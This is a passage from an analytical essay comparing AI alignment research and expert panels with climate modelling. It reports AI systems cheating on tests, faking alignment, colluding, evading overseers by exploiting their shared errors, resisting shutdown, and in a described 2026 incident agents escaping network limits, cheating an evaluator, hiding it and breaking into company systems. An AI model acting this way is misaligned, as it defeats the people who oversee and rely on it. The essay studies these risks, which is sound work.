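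The 20 systems cheated at rates ranging from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. This range shows that the systems behave differently, just as Venus and Mars have different temperatures. In CMIP, a range that wide would mean that modellers knew very little about the quantity. But these systems don't predict anything, so their average is not an estimate of some true cheating rate. It wouldn't even be a good guide to one company's next product, since Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs and its Gemini 4 Neon in 8%, both far below Gemini 3.8 Flash.

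Comparisons like this help people choose a system, and they could also supply the outcomes that forecasters lack for checking their predictions. Before Gray Swan tested Gemini 4 Neon, several groups could have predicted its cheating rate from what they knew about earlier systems. An intercomparison of those predictions would resemble CMIP much more closely than the tracker does.

### A hypothetical forecasting experiment

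The following hypothetical design would compare theories of how training generalises, meaning how a system behaves in situations unlike the ones it was trained on. Much of alignment depends on this, because developers can't train a system on every situation it will meet.

The organisers first specify a training run. They choose an AI system that anyone can download, then train it further on programming tasks, one in 20 of which has a deliberate flaw that lets the system earn full marks by cheating. They publish the starting system, the tasks and the scoring rule, which play the part of CMIP's forcing files.

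Next they define three measures: how often the trained system cheats on new programming tasks, how often it cheats on office work that was not part of its training, and how often it lies when a user asks whether it cheated. A separate team writes the test questions and keeps them private.

Five groups then record their predictions, with probabilities, before training begins. One group might expect the system to cheat only in programming, another might expect it to learn a general habit of cutting corners, and a third might expect the outcome to depend on whether the instructions seemed to permit cheating. A group that can't derive a probability from its theory would have to say so, which would also be useful to know.

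The organisers run the training several times with different random starting points to measure the natural variability in the results. They also train a control version on tasks without the flaw, and compare it with the other versions to measure the flaw's effect. After the separate team has tested every version, the organisers publish all the predictions and results.

Repetition lets this design produce evidence much faster than waiting for catastrophes. Suppose one theory gives an 80% chance that a flawed training run will lead to cheating on office work, and another gives 30%. If five independent experiments with different flaws produce such cheating four times, the results favour the first theory by

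(0.8⁴ × 0.2) / (0.3⁴ × 0.7) = about 14 to 1

The ten quiet years in the earlier example gave only 2.6 to 1. The organisers should also score a simple rule, such as predicting that each system will cheat as often as the previous one did, because a theory that predicts no better than the rule adds nothing to it.

After about 20 experiments, the organisers could measure the correlation between the groups' errors. For five groups and a correlation of 0.5, the earlier formula gives an effective number of 1.7. Alignment researchers could calculate this number for actual predictions, whereas climate scientists can calculate it for the present climate but not for the climate of 2100.

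Recent work suggests such experiments are practical. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on 20,111 agents running on six AI models. Agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work, and most of those that saw a cheat copied it. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen a successful cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. Rival groups could have predicted that gap. But Vaid changed only what the agents saw and did not retrain them, and the experiments tested one researcher's questions instead of scoring competing forecasts.

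The design has two weaknesses. If the trained system could recognise the tests and behave well only during them, the wrong theory would score well. Developers are also unlikely to publish the details of their most advanced training runs, so the experiments would have to use smaller or older systems, and a theory that works for those may fail for larger ones. Climate scientists had a similar problem when relationships they had found in one generation of models weakened in the next. The organisers could check for this problem by repeating the experiment on systems of increasing size. If the best theory for small systems did badly on slightly larger ones, its score would not justify trusting it on the largest.

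## Shared failures among alignment methods and AI overseers

No alignment method is reliable enough to trust on its own, so developers plan to combine several. Safety engineers call this defence in depth, and nuclear power stations use it so that if one barrier fails, another should hold. OpenAI has named it a core principle of its safety work. But as with the two dams in the previous section, extra barriers add little if the same conditions can make them all fail. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined how far seven alignment methods fail under the same conditions.

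### Ten safeguards and one shared cause

Dung and Mai imagine ten safeguards, each of which fails 10% of the time and any one of which could prevent a disaster alone. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten safeguards fail together is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, that probability is 10%, the same as with a single safeguard.

Real safeguards probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose that some condition with a probability of 2% defeats all of them, and that they otherwise fail independently. The probability that n safeguards all fail is then

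0.02 + 0.98 × aⁿ

where a is each safeguard's chance of failing when the shared condition is absent. If each still fails 10% of the time overall, a is about 8.2%.

| Number of safeguards | Independent failures | One shared condition | Perfectly correlated failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.7% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 2% | 10% |

Adding safeguards beyond the third barely helps. Developers would do better to make the shared condition rarer, or to look for one safeguard that still works when it occurs.

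This danger is easy to miss because the correlation between any two safeguards' failures in the example is only about 0.18. Applying the formula for the effective number of climate models gives 3.8 independent safeguards, which would all fail together about 0.02% of the time, whereas the true figure for the ten is 2%. The formula is meant for averaging, so it poorly estimates the chance that all the safeguards fail at once.

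Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that for three or more AI models, the correlations between pairs do not determine how often all of them fail together. Chen also compared the answers that 67 AI models gave to 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 problems (5.2%), while a standard calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The size of this gap is uncertain because there were only 17 such problems, but Chen also found that 18 models failed together on programming problems more often than predicted.

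### Seven methods and seven failure modes

Three of the methods Dung and Mai compare fit easily into how companies already train AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a system's answers, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another AI system rates the answers, following principles that people wrote. Weak-to-strong training uses a weaker supervisor's judgements to train a stronger system, in the hope that the system will outperform its supervisor.

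The other four would change more. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge picks the winner. In representation engineering, researchers find patterns in a system's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns. Scientist AI, proposed by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into parts that weaker AI systems can do, trains a stronger system on the combined result, and repeats the process.

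Dung and Mai define a failure mode as a condition under which an alignment method has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. They chose seven failure modes that could affect very different methods and assessed each method against all seven.

A method gives no protection if it is so expensive or limits a system so much that developers won't use it. Dung and Mai see little risk of this for RLHF and RLAIF, which also make products more useful, or for weak-to-strong training and representation engineering, which need few resources. Scientist AI would probably be much less capable than ordinary systems for the foreseeable future, and iterated amplification needs a person to split up every task. Debate takes several rounds and a human judge, but using AI in place of the judge might make it practical, so Dung and Mai leave open whether it would be too demanding for developers to use.

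Methods can also fail when AI systems become extremely capable or improve suddenly. RLHF is limited because people can't rate answers they don't understand, and a human judge might be unable to follow a debate between superhuman systems. RLAIF and weak-to-strong training depend on one generation of AI to supervise the next, which may not work if the gap in capability is too wide. One view is that representation engineering should work at any level of capability. Iterated amplification leaves a person in control of which skills a system learns.

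A system might pretend to share its developers' goals so that training does not change its real ones. This could undermine RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training, which all reward behaviour. It could also defeat representation engineering, because developers apply that method after the system has gained its abilities, when it may already be able to fool them. In debate, however, the opponent can expose the deception, and Scientist AI would have no goals to hide. RLAIF, weak-to-strong training and debate all use more than one AI system, so they also risk collusion between systems.

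Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a system behave badly in many unrelated situations. Researchers have produced it in systems trained with RLHF, and Dung and Mai see no reason why RLAIF, weak-to-strong training or debate would prevent it. Representation engineering might prevent it, since the effect is linked to recognisable patterns of internal activity. Those patterns form during early training on huge amounts of text, which Scientist AI and iterated amplification would skip.

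RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong training and debate also assume that checking work is much easier than doing it. Every method except Scientist AI could fail if a system learns to behave well only in situations like those in its training.

In the table below, "yes" means that the condition could defeat the method. Brackets show where the paper's text disagrees with its own table.

| Method | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard checking | Bad generalisation |
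|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLAIF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong training | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes (no) |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear (yes) | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
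| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No (yes) | No (yes) | No | No | Yes |

Some of these disagreements affect the conclusions. Dung and Mai write that systems working on different parts of a task under iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion. That would give the method four weaknesses instead of two, and they could no longer describe it as one of the two methods with the fewest. They also conclude in the text that extreme capability is a failure mode for Scientist AI, because goals might emerge on their own in a capable system and even a chatbot without goals could manipulate people. Their discussion of representation engineering leaves out bad generalisation, which they had earlier called a key weakness because the method may teach a system to deceive more effectively.

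### Which methods to combine

RLAIF and weak-to-strong training have identical rows in the table, and RLHF differs from them only on collusion. Dung and Mai attribute this similarity to a common training pipeline. All three methods start from a system already trained on a vast amount of text, then adjust it with examples and feedback. If the early training leaves deceptive tendencies, each method has to correct them with the same kind of adjustment.

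Debate and representation engineering overlap much less. The table lists only bad generalisation as a failure mode of both, and Dung and Mai conclude that using them together prevents almost all the others. That is too optimistic, because if AI systems both deceive and collude, the deception can defeat representation engineering while the collusion defeats debate. If deception and collusion each have a 20% chance and are independent, the chance of both is 4%. But systems that do one seem likely to do the other, which could raise the chance of both to as much as 20%.

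Judging by the table, representation engineering and Scientist AI are a better pair because they share no failure mode, whichever version of the disputed cells is right. But Scientist AI's main weakness is that developers may never build it.

Dung and Mai hope that publicly funded projects will develop Scientist AI and iterated amplification, because competing companies are unlikely to accept the cost. They think Scientist AI is the more practical of the two, and they want political action to make developers more willing to pay for safety. They ask AI companies to find out whether debate can work within ordinary training. They also rank generalisation among the most pressing research topics, because six of the seven methods depend on it.

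Their general advice is to favour methods that fail in unusual ways, even if those methods fail more often. Suppose an existing safeguard fails 10% of the time. Adding a second that fails 30% of the time, but independently, reduces the joint failure rate to 3%. Adding one that fails 5% of the time, but only when the first fails too, reduces it to 5%.

Dung and Mai based these judgements on reasoning, ran no experiments, and call their analysis highly exploratory. A "yes" in their table could stand for a small risk or a near-certainty, so nobody can calculate a correlation from it. They also left out monitoring, safety tests and governance, which may fail under different conditions and so add more protection than a fourth training method would. Other researchers could test the judgements with little effort by filling in a blank copy of the table before seeing Dung and Mai's answers.

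### How often AI overseers make the same mistake

Researchers have directly measured shared errors for one kind of safeguard, an AI system that checks another's work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, Helm (71 models and 14,042 questions) and Hugging Face (349 models and 12,032 questions). When two models both got a question wrong on Helm, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

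An overseer is unlikely to object to a mistake it would have made itself. Kim and colleagues showed this by grading other models against one model's answers. Models less accurate than that one got scores that were too high, especially when the same company had made both.

Accurate models agree often simply because they are both right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure that allows for this:

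similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. For two models that each get 90% of four-option questions right, it is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 / 3, or about 81%. If they actually agree 87% of the time, their similarity is about 0.3. The full version uses the probabilities the models give to each option, not just their final choices.

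Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. This trend held in all 14 subjects of one test and on most tasks in another.

They also had nine models judge whether written answers from 39 models were correct, without an answer key. Every judge favoured models similar to itself, even after allowing for how accurate those models were. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. In a separate experiment, weak-to-strong training improved the student most when teacher and student made different mistakes, so the method may become less effective if AI models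 keep growing more alike.

A model's internal activity can contain information that its answers don't reveal, so the errors of overseers that read this activity might be more independent. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested this idea on 15 open-weight models from five families, using five sets of true and false claims. For each model, they recorded which claims it accepted as true and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish true claims from false ones using the model's internal activity.

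They then measured false agreement, the share of false claims that two overseers both accept. If the overseers accept false claims with probabilities p and q, and their errors have a correlation of r,

false agreement = pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. Because the models tended to say yes too readily, Gorbett and colleagues adjusted the answers so that each model accepted as many claims as its probe did. With the simpler of their two main kinds of probe, they found:

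| | Models' answers | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| False agreement | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| Part expected by chance | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Part due to correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Correlation of errors | 0.25 | 0.28 |

The probes shared fewer errors than the models because they were more accurate, but their errors were no more independent. The probes also had an advantage in this comparison, since they had learned from labelled examples and the models had answered without any. Even so, disagreement between two probes exposed only about 40% of the errors made by the more accurate probe.

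Gorbett and colleagues can catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers, by asking overseers about both a claim and its opposite. If two overseers both accept "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", they share at least one error. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this check alone gave a lower bound of 2% to 11%. Like a test of whether a climate model conserves mass, the check misses errors that are self-consistent.

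### Families of AI models

Related AI models tend to make more similar errors than unrelated ones, as related climate models do. Kim and colleagues found that, for models on the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a company raised a pair's agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation between probes' errors of 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them.

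AI models can also share undisclosed origins, like climate models that reused another centre's code under a new name. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

But choosing overseers from different families does little to reduce false agreement. Gorbett and colleagues found 9.8% false agreement within families and 8.9% across them with one kind of probe, while with the other kind the rate was slightly higher across families. In their formula, false agreement depends on each overseer's error rate as well as the correlation between their errors. If two overseers each accept 10% of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces false agreement from 4.2% to 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 7%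 reduces it to 2.8%. Similarly, removing closely related models from a climate ensemble did little to raise its effective number of models.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine AI judges from seven model families gave only as much information as 2.2 independent judges. The three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different companies. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

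Similar training may explain why unrelated models fail alike. Goel and colleagues compared a Falcon model with a Llama model before and after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. The models' similarity rose from 0.04 to 0.17 after tuning, and a comparison of Falcon with Mistral gave nearly the same result. This fits Dung and Mai's explanation that models share weaknesses because they share a training pipeline, though the evidence comes from very few models.

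### Shared flaws or hard questions?

Growing similarity among accurate models is not necessarily a fault. As models improve, they stop missing easy questions, and their remaining errors fall on hard questions that most models get wrong, so even models developed independently may miss the same ones.

Mistakes in the answer key have a similar effect. If the key is wrong for 3% of questions, those questions make up at most 7.5% of the errors of a model that scores 60%, but up to 30% of the errors of one that scores 90%. Two accurate models would also tend to give the same correct answer to those questions and both be marked wrong. Answer-key mistakes don't seem to be the main cause, though. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a study of rough numerical estimates, flagged possible mistakes in 5.5% of its answer key, and removing those questions changed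 the models' average error per question by only 5.3%.

Question difficulty is harder to rule out as an explanation. Kim and colleagues partly avoid the problem by counting only identical wrong answers, since two models can both fail a hard question without choosing the same option out of ten. But some hard questions have one especially tempting wrong option. Goel and colleagues sorted questions by how many models answered them correctly and found about the same similarity at each level of difficulty, with a slight rise for the hardest. They concluded that difficulty explains little of the trend. However, they averaged over models of all abilities, so the test doesn't show that similarity rises with accuracy among equally hard questions.

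Two later studies reached opposite results on how much question difficulty explains the models' shared errors. Kohli measured a question's difficulty by how much the 100 people who answered it disagreed. Difficulty measured this way explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved, or 13.5% with finer levels of difficulty. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) instead estimated difficulty from the AI models' own results, for 72 models on Helm and 451 on Hugging Face. Accounting for difficulty greatly reduced the unexplained correlation between models, and in some cases reversed it.

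The two studies used different tests and defined "hard" differently. Suppose every AI model has learned the same myth from the internet. People who know better would agree on the answer, so Kohli's method would count the question as easy and the models' error as shared. A difficulty score based on the models' results would count the question as hard, and the shared flaw would not show up in the correlation. Kohli's method, in turn, can mistake difficulty for a shared flaw, because some questions are easy for people but hard for any AI model. The rise in similarity therefore probably reflects both difficulty and shared flaws, in unknown proportions. The frequency of identical wrong answers is the best evidence that shared flaws contribute.

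The remedy depends on the cause. More capable overseers might solve the hard questions, while a shared myth calls for different training data. Until the cause is addressed, a false claim gets past both overseers in either case. Climate modellers face a similar problem with clouds, which are hard to model and a source of shared error.

All these studies used questions with known answers, and the models were not trying to deceive anyone. A system trying to evade its overseers would have reason to look for the errors they share, so joint failure could be more common than these measurements suggest.

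## Expert panels on AI that follow the IPCC's example

Researchers have only begun to measure how often AI safeguards fail together, but governments already want scientists to tell them how serious the risk is. Two international bodies now try to answer that question. Like the IPCC, they assess existing research instead of doing their own.

The International AI Safety Report came out of a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Britain commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice dates the interim version to May 2024 and the first full edition to January 2025. A second edition followed in February 2026. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the European Union and the OECD each nominated an adviser, and the UK government expects the advisers to promote the findings at home. But *International AI Safety Report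 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) states that the more than 100 experts who contributed had full discretion over the content.

The United States was named on the first edition of the International AI Safety Report. According to the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, it commented on drafts of the second edition but then declined to sign it. At the IPCC, a single government can hold up a sentence by objecting to it. The US refusal did not stop the AI report from being published, but the report lost the backing of the country where most of the leading AI companies are based.

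The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) is a UN body. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members, who come from every region and serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate. Under its mandate, the panel does not cover military uses of AI, and its assessments should inform policy without prescribing it. The members first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 shorter sessions online. Their first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

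Besides Bengio, at least four members of the UN panel contributed to the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report: Hoda Heidari, Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf. The panel also cites the 2026 edition for several of its main points, including its account of alignment risks. A warning that appears in both the panel's work and the report therefore counts for little more than a warning in one of them, just as agreement between two climate models counts for less when they share an atmosphere component.

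### How they compare with the IPCC

Neither body asks governments to approve its text. Both also accept a wider range of evidence than a climate scientist would expect, because much AI research appears first as preprints or company reports. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) notes that the International AI Safety Report does not require its sources to be peer reviewed. Its criteria for a source are instead originality, impact and openness about methods and limitations.

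| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the text | Authors write the chapters, and governments approve the summary line by line | The experts decide, and government nominees advise | The 40 members decide |
| Evidence | Published research, including studies of CMIP's shared experiments | Sources the authors judge to be good, peer-reviewed or not | Research papers, preprints and company documents |
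| Time between main reports | Five to seven years | About a year | A year, with shorter briefs in between |
| Agreement and uncertainty | Fixed scales for confidence and likelihood | Identifies where experts already agree | "Broad consensus", with no fixed scale |

The UN panel has kept publishing since July, with a brief on misalignment in September. *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a notice from the UN's innovation network (UNIN), lists another brief in November.

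### What "broad consensus" leaves out

The panel's mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus, but its preliminary report has only a general disclaimer that the content represents "a broad consensus among its members" and that nobody is expected to endorse every point. It adds that the members' agreement is "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "unanimous". This wording could describe a panel in which two members had minor objections or one that had split 25 to 15 over whether humans could lose control of AI.

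A week later the website Tech Policy Press published *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026), a critique by researchers at Umeå University in Sweden. They object that the panel smoothed over its disagreements. They want it to publish how it reaches conclusions, what counts as consensus and what happens to minority views. They also want it to adopt calibrated language like the IPCC's and publicly declare each member's interests. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the critics do not oppose having one.

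The criticism that the panel smooths over disagreement fits some chapters better than others. On economics, the panel reports forecasts that range from a productivity gain of under 1% in ten years to a tenfold rise in output. It also cites both an American study that found a relative fall of about 15% in employment among young workers in jobs exposed to AI and Danish data that show almost no effect. Its passages on alignment don't contrast views in this way, although researchers disagree about alignment at least as much.

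Tucker and colleagues also point out that the panel warns against letting developers assess themselves, yet relies heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. This is partly fair, since the panel's discussion of AI and software security cites Anthropic's announcements about its own systems. But it also cites Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, which reported that its security fixes rose from 20 to 30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026, after it began using advanced AI models. Mozilla was checking its own software, so its figures are better evidence than an AI developer's test scores.

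The preliminary report contains a partial defence of the panel's independence. Members promise not to take instructions from any government, and the staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on content. The panel also states that it had full discretion over what to include, which partly answers the critics' question about whether governments can filter its findings. These statements don't explain how 40 people settled their differences. Three months was little time to write down a procedure, but lack of time won't justify the same omission in the 2027 report.

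### Where the experts agree about alignment

The panel's firmest statements on alignment are that nobody yet has reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous AI systems, and that science cannot guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. It also reports laboratory cases in which systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and growing evidence that systems can recognise when they are being tested. Experts with very different fears can accept all this, because a lack of guarantees is compatible with a small risk or a large one. The panel does not compare training methods such as RLHF and debate, or estimate how likely any of them is to fail. It supports one of its statements about control with a single citation, a theoretical paper from 2015.

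The sharpest disputes are about extreme outcomes. Bommasani notes that the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report also found experts most divided on these. That edition recorded some agreement on method in a related debate about whether developers should release their models openly. Experts broadly agreed to judge openness by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what already exists, but disagreed about how large that risk is.

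In September the UN panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* examined in detail an incident that took place between May and July 2026, when OpenAI was training and testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks. The agents got around network restrictions, passed messages between runs that were supposed to be separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. The panel drew on the two companies' disclosures, an investigation by METR and wider research.

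This brief comes closer to what the critics had asked for in July. The panel records that some experts find human extinction plausible while others think it highly unlikely, and it gives no probability because no reliable estimate exists. The panel is less careful in its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, where it declares that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling" without the confidence level that the IPCC would require for such a finding.

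Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), three of the July critics, then disputed what kind of failure it had been. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, they argue that the agents did what their developers had built them to do. In their view, if a company gives an agent a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforces its rules weakly, a harmful shortcut is the logical result. They would hold the company liable rather than look for a technical fix. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, had made a similar complaint about the preliminary report.

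The panel partly agrees, calling neglect of basic cybersecurity the immediate lesson, but it is more worried that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and knowingly break safety rules. Both accounts could be true of the same incident, and a company could be liable under either. On the critics' account, better security would prevent the next incident, whereas on the panel's it would take different training.

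### No CMIP behind the statements

Several laboratories could help settle this by giving agents the same tasks in four versions, with or without a legitimate way to succeed and with or without strictly enforced rules. If the agents stopped breaking rules whenever they had a legitimate route, that would support the critics' explanation, and if they continued, it would support the panel's. CMIP uses the same approach when it reruns the past with one forcing at a time.

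Neither body's statements rest on a shared programme of this kind. The UN panel reports that countries have no comparable standards for evaluating AI, that tests of agents are hard to reproduce, and that companies set their own danger thresholds without outside checks. Shared tests do exist for capabilities. For example, the panel reported that the best score on a set of PhD-level science questions had risen from 36% in 2023 to about 95%. It has no similar series for alignment, so it has to rely on individual studies and incidents, which differ in their systems, tasks and definitions of misbehaviour.

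### Two proposals for doing better

In December 2025, United Nations University published *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief on what makes scientific panels work. It recommends keeping assessment separate from regulation, drawing on social science and private companies as well as academic research, and finding new ways to handle the volume of evidence. It presents the UN's committee on atomic radiation as a model of stability. The committee has assessed radiation risks since 1955 with money from the UN's regular budget, and it leaves safety standards to other bodies.

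The most useful case is an international assessment of agriculture that had the agreement of experts but failed to win over some governments. More than 400 experts worked on it between 2005 and 2008, and the United States, Canada and Australia rejected the result, which criticised industrial farming. Both AI bodies run the same risk because they avoided the IPCC's slow approval process and so gave up the commitment from governments that comes with it.

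Velasco and colleagues argue from case histories and do not test whether the features they recommend caused the successes. Velasco also works for the UN office that coordinates the AI panel's secretariat, so their praise for the panel's design is not impartial. Some of their advice is also hard to put into practice, because the panel needs people who know what happens inside AI companies, and those people have the most obvious conflicts of interest.

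Bommasani, writing before the UN panel existed, wanted scientists to organise the work themselves. He distinguishes summarising evidence from forming a consensus, and argues that nobody was trying to form a consensus on AI policy. He considers the International AI Safety Report the best summary available and would keep it in that role. He wants NeurIPS, an annual AI research conference that drew over 16,000 people in 2024, to form the consensus. It could start with a year-round working group, a special track for papers, and debates with surveys of researchers before and after the conference.

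Some AI researchers will object that they disagree too much to reach consensus. Bommasani replies that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently and reached consensus only through sustained effort. But climate scientists could run shared experiments while they argued, which the comparison leaves out. Thousands of researchers who have read the same papers may not have formed their opinions independently, and a survey doesn't show whether they did. NeurIPS also depends heavily on money from the AI industry. Bommasani acknowledges this problem but thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage it.

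He suggests that researchers first try to agree on which evaluations of AI systems are valid and what they cost to run. This topic is a better choice than his method. Researchers would be agreeing about experiments instead of conclusions, and an alignment version of CMIP would need that agreement anyway.

### Whether to wait for the experiments

There is a good case that consensus on alignment is premature. Unless experts assess risk under the same conditions, two who disagree may be thinking of different AI systems or safeguards, and a panel cannot tell whether they disagree about anything else. An early consensus could also anchor later work and leave out the extreme outcomes on which experts disagree, as the IPCC's 2007 sea level projections did.

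The Charney committee is a partial counterexample, since it published a sound range for climate sensitivity a decade before the first systematic comparison of climate models. But its members estimated one defined quantity from well-understood physics, and alignment researchers have no such quantity yet.

The case for acting now is that clear evidence may come too late to use, which the UN panel calls the evidence dilemma. The panel cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the length grows three- to eightfold in a year and at least 380-fold in five years. A panel working at the IPCC's speed would be describing systems that nobody used any more. The UN panel's September brief made no recommendations, but two days after it was published, Bengio, a co-chair of the panel, told the UN Security Council that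 governments should license the most advanced AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Even if he is right, a co-chair who campaigns for a policy makes it harder for the panel to look neutral.

Governments can often act without settling the scientific dispute. Suppose one expert gives a disaster a 1% chance and another gives it 10%, and a safeguard would halve the chance. The first expert should value the safeguard at 0.5% of the damage the disaster would cause, and the second at 5%. If the safeguard costs 0.3% of the damage, both should support it. If it costs 2%, only the second should, and the decision depends on which of them is right.

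Incident reporting and shared tests probably have small drawbacks. The same may be true of the liability that Tucker, Dignum and Ericson favour, because it does not require anyone to expect a catastrophe. However, the panel warns that courts would struggle to establish causes and that some losses could exceed what one firm can pay. Licensing could have much larger drawbacks if it delayed useful systems or protected large companies from competition, so the case for it depends more on the probabilities that the experts dispute.
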